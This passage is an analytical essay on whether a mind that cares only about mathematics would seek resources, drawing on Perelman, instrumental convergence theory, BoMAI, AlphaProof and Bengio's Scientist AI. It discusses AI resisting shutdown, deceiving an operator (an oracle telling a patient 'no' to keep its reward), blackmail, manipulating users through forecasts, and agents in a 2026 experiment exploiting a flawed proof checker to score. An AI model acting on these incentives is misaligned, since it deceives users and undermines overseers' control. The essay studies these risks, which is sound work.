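Fields Medal winners are a fairer sample, because the committee chooses them for their theorems and not for the way they live. According to Nasar and Gruber, the International Mathematical Union had awarded forty-four medals in nearly seventy years before Perelman's, and nobody had refused one. Perelman's refusal was therefore rare even among the best mathematicians. We can't infer how many of the others were ambitious, since a person with little interest in fame may still accept a medal out of politeness.

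Perelman, Hamilton and Shing-Tung Yau all had exceptional mathematical ability, but it didn't give them the same ambitions. Hamilton, who also worked on the problem, rode horses, went windsurfing and treated mathematics as one of life's pleasures. Yau, who encouraged Hamilton to pursue the problem, had won a Fields Medal, directed mathematics institutes in Beijing and Hong Kong, and organised a large conference with the Chinese government's support. Nasar and Gruber portray Yau as anxious about his standing, and he objected so strongly that he threatened to sue. Whether or not that portrait is fair, he took on far more public business than Perelman.

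The record is also biased in the other direction. Perelman emailed a summary of his first paper to about a dozen mathematicians, and the following spring he spent weeks lecturing on the proof in the United States. If he had kept the proof to himself, nobody would cite him as an example, and nobody cites the gifted child whose mother never found a mathematics club. The most unworldly people may therefore be missing from the record, either because they never told anyone what they had solved or because nobody helped them develop their talent.

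Because there are biases in both directions, we can't infer from a few famous lives how often great ability comes with worldly ambition. The weaker conclusion still holds, because it requires only one able person without much ambition for wealth or power, and Perelman seems to be such a person.

### Why a mathematician can do without money

If Perelman really had wanted only proofs, it isn't obvious that the million dollars would have helped him much. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals seems to imply that he should have taken the money, since resources help with almost any goal. But the money couldn't have made him more intelligent, and although he could have hired assistants, Gromov said that he didn't need any help and liked to be alone. The prize would also have brought publicity and probably requests for money, and he valued quiet. When he went back to St Petersburg in 1995,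 he told colleagues that he worked better in Russia, which is a good instrumental reason for taking a badly paid job.

Bostrom allows for this, because he accepts that an agent may not find extra resources worth the effort. Once a human mathematician has food, a quiet room and access to other people's papers, more money adds little to his ability to prove theorems. A machine might keep benefiting from more money for much longer, or indefinitely, if it can buy hardware and use it to search for proofs. So we can't infer from Perelman's modest life that a machine equally devoted to theorems would seek few resources.

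People are also awkward evidence about machines because their motives are messy. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) lists the "messy case of human motivations" among four possible challenges to the theory that AI systems will have fixed final goals and predictable instrumental ones. He concludes that the challenges call for caution but are far from conclusive. Perelman's motives were messy in this way. He loved mathematics but apparently gave it up because he wanted it to be honest and disliked being watched. His case fits the earlier point that great ability doesn't seem to require a fixed final goal.

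But Perelman certainly had goals. Forrest writes that he spent seven years on Poincaré's conjecture. In 1996, when he thought he saw a way past the obstacles that had stopped Hamilton, he wrote to Hamilton hoping to collaborate. Hamilton didn't reply, so Perelman carried on alone. This persistence through obstacles is excellent evidence that he had the goal of solving the problem. Erdős pursued mathematics just as stubbornly while staying in one spare bedroom after another. Their lives give us good reason to think that great ability doesn't bring a desire for wealth or power, but both men very much wanted the answers to their problems, so neither is an example of a problem solver that wants nothing.

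## Whether goals about mathematics alone stay out of the physical world

Perelman and Erdős wanted answers to their problems. Getting an answer is a physical event that happens on a particular day in a particular brain, whereas a theorem has no date or location. So when people say that a mind cares only about mathematics, they may mean that it wants to get answers or that it cares only about the theorems themselves, and these goals lead to different behaviour.

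### Three goals that sound alike

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. If true, it implies a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The prover's goal could be that the hypothesis *is true*, that the prover *possesses a proof* of it, or that the prover *returns a proof* using given means, such as one computer for one week, and then stops.

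Nothing the prover does can affect whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose it is 90% sure of the hypothesis, and its utility is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Searching for a proof, doing nothing, setting fire to the building and any other action then all have an expected utility of 0.9, so the goal gives the prover no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, a football fan watching a recording of last night's match can hope that her team won but can't affect the result.

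Of the goals above, only the wish that the hypothesis be true is strictly abstract. It gives the prover no reason to act in the physical world, but no reason to do mathematics either. A system with only this goal could still be a superb problem solver, but something else, such as a habit left over from training, would have to make it solve problems.

Wanting the hypothesis to be true is also different from wanting to be confident that it is true. The prover could become confident by editing its memory, much as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its stored count of wins without playing.

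A prover can come to possess a proof through actions. Someone or something has to find the proof, and it has to be stored as a pattern in the prover's memory. That memory is inside the prover, so possessing the proof isn't a material-world goal. But the search takes time and electricity, and events outside the prover affect whether it gets enough of both.

Returning a proof is, strictly speaking, a very small goal about the material world, because the proof has to appear on a screen or in a file that someone can read. Yet a prover with this goal may do much less in the world than one whose goal is to possess a proof by any means. A goal's subject is therefore a poor guide to how far a system would go to achieve it.

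### Why a proof-seeker might want the planet

In a classic example, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might decide to consume the Earth for material to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports this example, citing a well-known textbook.

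The machine needs matter and energy for more hardware, and it has a reason to prevent interruptions until the search succeeds. As with Omohundro's chess robot, this reasoning applies even if the machine doesn't value computers for their own sake or fear death.

Bostrom's example of an agent that calculates the decimals of pi works the same way, except that its task, unlike finding a proof, never ends. Bostrom accepts that its owners might be able to set things up so that it gets the most digits by being helpful. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once. Its past good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do once it had better options.

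Bostrom thinks that even a mind with goals only about mathematics would benefit from more than the hardware it needs to run. Extra resources could make it faster, keep it running for longer, and provide backups and defences. He argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to collect resources from beyond it, to work out the best use of the region and to protect it. A prover's memory is such a region. Bostrom also expects resources to become very easy to acquire for a civilisation with advanced technology, because a single self-copying spacecraft would be enough to start collecting them across much of the universe.

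But an agent won't necessarily choose something just because it would help, since there may be a better option. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of paying one person $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco when someone else would sell you one for $400. Likewise, a good idea might shorten the search for a proof more than a planet full of computers would, and Perelman solved his problem without any such equipment. Arbital adds that it is harder to find a better alternative to a very general strategy, such as acquiring resources, than to a specific one, such as mining them with pickaxes. How far an agent would go to acquire resources depends on how much they help and what it would have to give up to get them.

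### How many machines to buy

Suppose that each machine finds a proof at a rate of 0.01 a year, that the machines search independently, and that the prover wants a proof within ten years. If it has n machines, its chance of success is

P(n) = 1 − e^(−0.01 × 10 × n) = 1 − e^(−0.1n).

With one machine, the chance of success is about 0.095. With a hundred, it is about 0.99995. If machines cost nothing, the prover should always get another one, however many it has, because each addition removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of failure.

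Now suppose that having a proof is worth 1 unit of utility and that each machine costs 0.05. The prover should choose n to maximise

U(n) = 1 − e^(−0.1n) − 0.05n.

The prover does best by buying about seven machines, which give it a chance of success of about 0.50. The seventh machine raises that chance by 0.052, slightly more than it costs, but an eighth would raise it by only 0.047, which is less than it costs. The prover therefore has no reason to consume the Earth.

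Each time machines become ten times cheaper, the best number to buy rises by only about 23, from 7 to 30 and then to 53. A very hard problem and very cheap machines together make Minsky's outcome possible. If the problem were a billion times harder and the machines a billion times cheaper, the best number would be about seven billion. For calculating pi, however, if every digit is worth the same and every machine produces the same number of digits, then whenever one machine is worth buying, so is the next.

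A deadline also affects how many machines the prover wants, though not in a simple way:

| Deadline | Best number of machines | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 7 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 7 | 0.75 |
| 100 years | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 years | 1 | 0.99995 |

With only five years, a machine's chance of success is slightly below 0.05, so buying even one isn't worth the price. With a thousand years, one machine is almost certain to succeed and a second would be wasteful, but the prover has a strong reason to keep anyone from turning off the machine it relies on. A longer deadline can therefore remove the reason to buy more hardware and create a reason to guard what the prover already has. A very short deadline removes both reasons if there isn't enough time to buy a machine or deal with a threat.

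We can calculate how much the prover gains by avoiding interruption. Suppose again that it has seven machines and a ten-year deadline, but that the owners might close the project at any time, at a rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of finding a proof falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The prover would give up about 0.17 units of utility to remove the risk of closure, more than it has to give up to get three machines.

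Restricting how a goal may be achieved can remove the incentive to buy hardware. Suppose a prover's goal is to return a proof within ten years using only the machine it already has, and a proof found any other way is worth nothing. A second machine would then be useless to it. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an agent that wants to make paperclips *without using any superconductors* has no reason to build superconducting cables, however useful they are to other paperclip makers.

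Even with the limit on machines, the prover has some reason to stop the owners from closing the project, because the possibility of closure lowers the single machine's chance of success from 0.095 to 0.061. To remove that reason, the goal would need to make closure no worse for the prover than continuing, or also rule out interfering with the owners.

Another idea is to let the prover accept any plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If a chance of 0.09 is good enough, one machine is sufficient, but so are a hundred, and the rule gives the prover no reason to prefer fewer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that a satisficer could even meet its target by building another powerful agent to pursue the goal for it.

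### What an agent does with things it doesn't care about

The prover in this example had to pay for its machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what happens when an agent can take resources from a part of the world that means nothing to it. Their model has these components:

1. The universe consists of regions, each of which is in some state.
2. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and divides its resources among them. A resource can be anything that makes further actions available, such as energy, matter or a new technique.
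3. Actions change the states of the regions. They can also use up resources or produce new ones.
4. When everything is over, the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent chooses whichever possible strategy gives the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. Suppose one region is the prover's memory and another is a nearby town. If the prover cares only about having a proof in its memory, it has no preference about what happens to the town, including whether the town is harmed.

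Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that preserves the resources it requires and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is a rough example, because the panels eventually give back more energy than it took to make them. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with some optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.

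That theorem leaves open whether the agent would choose that strategy, since other strategies might do just as well. The next theorem is stronger. If a cheap lunch in the region would provide the resources for a strategy that beats the best result the agent can get elsewhere without them, then *every* optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A little concern for the town may not be enough to protect it. Suppose the prover's utility for the town varies by at most 0.1 between its best and worst states. If stripping the town would raise the prover's chance of a proof from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain of 0.2 is more than the prover could lose by harming the town, so it does better by stripping the town.

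The stronger theorem does not apply to a prover whose only goal is for the Riemann hypothesis to be true. Its utility is the same whatever it does, so no resources could raise that utility. Destroying the town and leaving it alone are therefore both optimal for this prover.

They illustrate the model with a toy universe made of symbols. Each region has a fixed number of places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains 000, and doesn't care about the town, which contains 111. Using only its own region, it can burn one 0 and use the energy to turn another into a 1, which leaves it with a single 1. If it burns everything in the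 town, it gets enough energy to turn all three of its 0s into 1s, and this is true however much the people in the town value their own 1s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several hopeful suggestions about superintelligent machines, including some writers' expectations that they will trade with people or leave for space, where resources are abundant. In the model, the agent trades only when trade gets it more than force would. Abundant resources in space also don't make the Earth's worthless. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square metre contain around a hundred million joules. Anyone arguing that the agent would leave the Earth alone would have to show that these resources aren't worth collecting.

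The mathematics is simple, as the paper acknowledges, and the theorems follow from strong assumptions. The agent knows what all its actions will do and always finds the best strategy. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can't easily represent damage to the agent. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by spending a century dismantling the town before it returns to mathematics, whereas that delay would matter to a real prover with a ten-year deadline.

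### What follows if desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence and asks whether it makes catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligent machine. Unlike Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he allows for an agent that cares about what it does along the way. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that most wants to calculate digits of pi and must decide whether to continue or take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. Sia might prefer not to interrupt her calculations, and Gallow thinks we shouldn't choose a model that rules this out from the start. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

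Gallow then asks what we should expect from Sia if we know nothing about what she wants. He represents her desires with a function that assigns a number to each complete way the world could turn out, and he draws these numbers at random. We don't expect any outcome to satisfy her better than any other. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and learning one number doesn't help us predict the rest.

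It follows that for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, she is equally likely to do either. This is a much weaker claim than that nearly every agent would want the power station. Gallow proves that with three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each, provided her desires can depend on which option she took. He finds some biases, but none is simply a bias towards resources or survival.

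One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many outcomes, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle, like the average of ten dice. If an action has only one possible outcome, its expected utility depends on a single number, which is more often extreme, so the action is more likely to be the best or the worst. If the numbers have a bell-shaped distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and ½ for four equally likely outcomes. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their chances of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or improving one's own mind generally leaves less to chance, and suspects that self-improvement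 may leave more.

Sia also tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees five prizes on successive days and can take only one. If her desires for them all come from the same distribution, there is a one in five chance that the first is her favourite, so she will probably wait. This tendency can also lead her to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, Sia, with her random desires, is more likely to choose roulette, because more possible choices follow it.

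The remaining bias is the closest to what Bostrom predicted, and it favours Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her present desires, she will choose the prize she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose the first. There are then three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets either prize, or she changes them and gets the first. If her desires for these outcomes all come from the same distribution, she keeps her present desires two times out of three. Gallow expects something similar in many other decisions, though he doesn't say how many.

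He concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that these biases give only weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. This is a good answer to the claim that almost any goal would make an agent seek power, but it seems less reassuring about a prover, whose goal is nothing like a random draw. Random desires cover every detail of the world, so Sia will almost certainly prefer either that the town survives or that it doesn't. A prover that wants only to possess a proof doesn't care about the town, which is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume.

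How widely we should expect convergence therefore depends on how we count goals. Arbital proposes to count only goals that a short computer program can express, and to call a strategy convergent if at least 90% of them seem to favour it. A short program can't specify detailed preferences about every town, so most of these goals are probably indifferent to many things. But Arbital judges the 90% by intuition rather than calculation. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it likely to want that specific task, and he thinks it fair to ask whether an intelligent machine needs desires at all.

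### An agent in a sealed room

A short deadline and a limit on means can remove a prover's reasons to act in the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines the two in a design for a general reinforcement learner called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Most agents that maximise reward would have an incentive to take control of whatever supplies it. BoMAI is supposed to lack this incentive even if it can work out exactly how to take control.

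BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If anyone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI maximizes only the total reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over, so even control of the whole planet couldn't increase that reward.

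BoMAI also has to be intelligent. It considers many possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions so that it can learn from the results, and these episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually collect at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but they don't prove this.

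This proof assumes that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. Since nobody knows the true model, BoMAI would have to consider an enormous number of models and simulate the entire world many times over. Cohen and colleagues admit that this makes the design wildly impractical. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the design impractical and compares it with the early theory that made modern chess programs possible.

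A subtler problem is that BoMAI could misidentify its reward. It may think its reward is the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory. Both ideas predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But if BoMAI accepted the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting some process after leaving the room that would eventually change the number. Therefore, even if the arrangement makes outside influence useless, BoMAI must also believe that it does.

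Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β means a heavier penalty. To predict rewards that depend on outside events, a model must keep track of those events as well as the room, which should take more memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this fault needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

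The assumption about memory is plausible but unproven. The evidence offered for it is that, among successful game-playing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it is far from showing that a harmful model of the whole world always needs more memory than a true one.

Another weakness is that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what BoMAI does before it eventually settles on a harmless model. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it should learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* replied that long-run safety is easier to prove than it sounds if we assume that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime.

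Other objections concern the operator, who can carry ideas out of the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that look good to the operator, whether or not they are right. Wei Dai, one of the prizewinners, describes a patient who asks whether his symptoms require emergency treatment. If BoMAI correctly says yes, the patient will leave and the reward will stop, so BoMAI has an incentive to say no. Dai also worries that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a world view that calls for generous rewards, and that the operator might then spread it to other people. Cohen replies that BoMAI would have no reason to make those ideas dangerous outside the room, so a catastrophe would have to be an accident. Such an accident seems unlikely but not impossible.

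BoMAI might also resort to blackmail, since its goals give it no reason to avoid causing damage outside. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could keep the threat from being carried out by doing nothing after leaving.

Many of these worries shrink if the task is to prove theorems. Cohen and colleagues note that a program can replace the operator for tasks that it can score automatically, and a proof checker is such a program. The prover would then have nobody in the room to flatter or threaten. If the checker had a fault, the prover might exploit it, but the result would be a worthless proof rather than damage outside the room. Someone would still have to read the proofs, and the room would still have to be as well sealed as its designers believe.

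### When a mathematical goal leads to action

A goal about mathematics gives a system reason to act in the outside world when four conditions hold together:

- An action can affect whether the system achieves the goal. The truth of a theorem fails this condition, but possessing a proof satisfies it.
- More hardware, time or protection would help by more than it costs, and by more than any alternative would. A hard problem and cheap resources make this likely.
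- The help would arrive in time, and the goal allows it.
- The system can recognise the opportunity and has some way to take it.

The last condition concerns ability more than goals. According to Arbital, a program won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more hardware. But a system could also learn through training to seek hardware without understanding why it helps, if programmers give it more hardware, its results improve, and they reinforce whatever it did beforehand.

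Whether a brilliant mind that cares only about mathematics would leave the physical world alone depends on which goal it has. If it wants only that certain theorems be true, it will leave the world alone, but that goal gives it no reason to prove anything. If it wants to possess proofs by whatever means, it has no final goal about the world outside itself, but may still dismantle that world to get them. A mind that wants to return one proof from one machine by Friday could be both industrious and harmless, as long as its goal also gives it no reason to resist being turned off. The orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to think such a mind is impossible. But a developer who asks for a proof by Friday has only specified the task, and training may produce a system with a different goal.

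## Proposals for capable systems without goals of their own

Developers who worry that training will produce the wrong goal could confine the system's task to a formal world, such as a board game, so that any goal it acquires is unlikely to concern anything outside that world. Alternatively, they could try to build a system that has no goals. Engineers have had great success with the first approach, but systems designed to have no goals exist mostly as proposals.

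### Training on a board and in a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AI program AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any person. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network alone would suggest. The program plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network to match the search results. A better network makes the next search more efficient, so the cycle can repeat until the gains run out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaZero as a system that became superhuman by learning from data it had produced.

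AlphaZero learned in a tiny world. Bengio and colleagues point out that the rules of Go fit on one page of code. Nothing off the board affects the outcome of a game.

AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, uses AlphaZero's method to prove theorems, treating proof as a game. It works in Lean, a language for what *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls formal reasoning, which yields proofs that a machine can check. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a position in the game consists of the facts proved so far and the statement that still needs a proof. A move is a tactic, a command that carries out a standard step of reasoning. For example, if the statement is that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2, the induction tactic replaces it with two easier statements, one about the first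 case and one about getting from each case to the next. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

The training went roughly as follows:

1. The developers took a language model and trained it further on mathematics, Lean and computer code. This became the solver.
2. Another language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the full training set at 80 million formal problems.
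3. The solver attempted the problems and Lean checked the results. Reinforcement learning made the successful tactics more likely.
4. When AlphaProof faced a very hard problem, it trained again on that problem and many variants of it before giving an answer.

A bad translation does little damage in this scheme because the result is still a problem whose proofs Lean can check.

In 2024, AlphaProof became the first AI to reach medal level in a top mathematical competition, performing at silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other systems have since done better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, a very hard competition for university students, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the twelve problems, and both AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent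 solved all twelve. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by Erdős. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in 2026, many with Lean versions.

AlphaProof behaves as if it has a goal in the ordinary sense of the word. Lean users also use "the goal" to mean the statement that still needs a proof. If one tactic leads nowhere, AlphaProof tries another, and it does this for theorems it has not encountered before. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and by that standard AlphaProof is goal-directed too.

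But AlphaProof's goal seems limited to Lean. The positions it receives don't describe its computer, its owners or its electricity supply, so it can't detect that more hardware would help or that someone is about to turn it off. The solver began as a language model and may retain some information about such things, but it can act only by applying proof tactics, which can't be used to buy a computer. AlphaProof is better evidence for the existence claim than Perelman is, at least within mathematics, because we know what it can observe and do, whereas we have to guess at Perelman's motives.

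This is less certain to remain true as provers become more general. Seed-Prover was trained to use software tools, Aristotle also reasons informally, and Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two human experts to formalise a theorem. The checker can also be a weak point. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The cheating agents produced only worthless proofs, but they had found an unintended way to score.

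### Oracles and tools

Most people want an AI that knows about more than board games and proofs. An older idea is to let it know about everything but allow it only to answer questions. AI safety writers call this system an oracle.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI. He called it "tool AI" and compared it to Google Maps. The program works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Google Maps doesn't try to get the driver to go anywhere. Karnofsky thought that much more powerful software might work the same way, and that the Institute had neglected this possibility. Eric Drexler later proposed a similar view of AI as a resource for people to direct.

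Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading example because its answers are easy to judge. A driver mainly wants to know how long a route takes. A plan to cure a disease would have far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the program would have to choose which plans to show and which consequences to mention. Without an accurate model of what people care about, it might leave out the side effect that mattered most.

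This is a good reply to the claim that tools are automatically safe, but it doesn't show that a powerful tool must have goals of its own. The patient could die because the program was bad at identifying what was worth mentioning, even if it had no goals.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is a more detailed design for an oracle. The part that generates theories, the *world model*, doesn't settle on one of them. It gives each theory a weight that depends on how simple the theory is and how well it predicts the data. In symbols, if theory T takes ℓ(T) bits to write down and D is the data,

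P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−ℓ(T)) · P(D | T).

As in Legg and Hutter's formula, every extra bit halves the starting weight. To estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the part that answers questions, the *inference machine*, averages over the theories according to their weights:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D).

Suppose a laboratory asks whether a new procedure will cause a dangerous leak. Two theories fit the data equally well. The first gives a leak a probability of 0.001, and the second, which is one bit longer, gives it 0.9. The first theory therefore gets a weight of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3, so the weighted average is about 0.30. A system that used only the highest-weighted theory would have reported 0.001.

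The theories have to explain why people write things as well as what is true. If a newspaper says that a bank is sound, the data record only that the newspaper said so. It may have said so because the bank is sound, or because the owner wanted to prevent a panic. A system that only predicts text can learn to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI would separately estimate how likely the bank is to be sound.

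Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires three ingredients, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has almost none.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others that the evidence doesn't dictate. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs as accurately as it can has no such preference, but one whose designers made mistakes about cats count double does.

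The Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent without having any goals, and its design limits its possible actions to giving probabilities. Removing either goal-directedness or the ability to act should be enough to prevent most loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues restrict both in case one restriction fails.

One proposal is to build a system that answers only questions with a single correct answer, on the reasoning that it then couldn't use its answers to pursue anything. With unlimited computing power, training would lead to exactly that answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it hard to carry out a plan.

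Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to plan scientific experiments, which seem to require an agent. A generator would favour experiments whose results would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would decide which ones to carry out. Similarly, a theoretical physicist can tell colleagues which measurement would settle a dispute and leave them to make it.

The Scientist AI proposal is the most careful attempt so far to describe a highly capable system with no goals, but it is still a research plan. Researchers have tried the underlying methods only in particular fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The guarantee of a unique correct answer holds in the limit of unlimited computing power, and any real system would only approximate that answer. Bengio and colleagues plan first to adapt an existing language model to estimate the risks of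 other systems' actions, and later to train a Scientist AI from scratch. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the idea.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle can affect the world through people who believe it. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.1 if an oracle announces 0.1, but with probability 0.99 if it announces 0.99, because alarmed depositors will rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give.

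The problem is worse if the oracle's goal is to make its future forecasts score well. A common score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The reassuring forecast would score about −0.33 on average and the alarming one about −0.06, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict, so the oracle would score higher by causing the collapse.

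Genewein and colleagues conclude that an oracle that interacts with a lasting world is an agent whose actions are the text it produces. Even if its only goal is to reduce its future errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

Bengio and colleagues accept that this would be dangerous, but say the Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, not on the success of its future forecasts. Its answers therefore couldn't change the outcomes it trains on, such as what happened to a bank last year. That seems to remove the incentive to influence events, as long as developers don't keep retraining it on events its own answers have influenced.

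The problem of choosing between two accurate forecasts remains. Bengio and colleagues propose that users ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. This question has one answer, because the forecast can't affect the depositors. But the answer may be less useful when people do see the forecast. If an oracle predicts a traffic jam on the assumption that no driver hears the prediction, the jam may not happen once drivers hear it.

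The question must also be consistent with what the system knows. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. If the system is certain that B is false, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer is mathematically allowed. Bengio and colleagues want to screen out such questions and have a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would do harm.

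### Asking for plans and adding a loop

If the Scientist AI can estimate how likely a given plan is to succeed, a user can ask it for the plan most likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues admit that the dangers of instrumental goals could then return, even though the system has no reward to maximise. For example, a plan to prove the Riemann hypothesis by any means might include taking over a power station, because doing so would make a proof more likely.

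Their answer is a guardrail, another copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the probability that a plan will cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a limit people have chosen, the system withholds the plan. In the laboratory example, a limit of 0.01 would block the procedure, even though it is safe according to the single best theory. The guardrail would average over different interpretations of "harm" in the same way, so a plan that exploited a loophole in one interpretation might still fail under another. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. It is a reasonable defence against accidents, but it can't help if the user switches it off.

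A user could also turn the predictor into an agent with a short program:

1. Ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. Do it.
3. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

The program supplies the memory that the Scientist AI lacks, and carries out the actions. Bengio and colleagues don't consider a language model goal-directed by itself if it has learned only to predict human text, but they note that people can already add such a program to one. They want guardrails here too, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

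This objection is strong against the idea that a system without goals must be safe. It is much weaker against the claim that such a system can exist, because the predictor is unchanged, even though the combination of predictor and program has a goal.

An agent could also develop inside the predictor without anyone adding it. One of the theories in the world model might explain the data well and also contain instructions for pursuing some aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that those instructions would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits would divide its starting weight by 1,024 (2^10), and a complicated scheme would need many more. Scheming would also use computing power that the system needs for prediction. This makes a hidden agent less likely in the ideal system, but a real network would only approximate the ideal, and Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

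### An oracle that only proves theorems

If ordinary answers give an oracle too much influence, its owners could limit how much it can say. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* explores an extreme version of this idea in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who doubts it would be safe.

Alice first suggests an AI that only answers questions. When Bob objects, she seals it in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, then uses three layers of simulation to hide its hardware from it, and then limits its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even one bit is enough for an AI with a bad goal to steer people towards the worse of two policies when they ask it which is better.

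Alice gives up asking for advice and instead has the AI try to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms. A separate checker will read the proof, output 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then be destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't get an invalid one past a sound checker, and nobody reads what it wrote.

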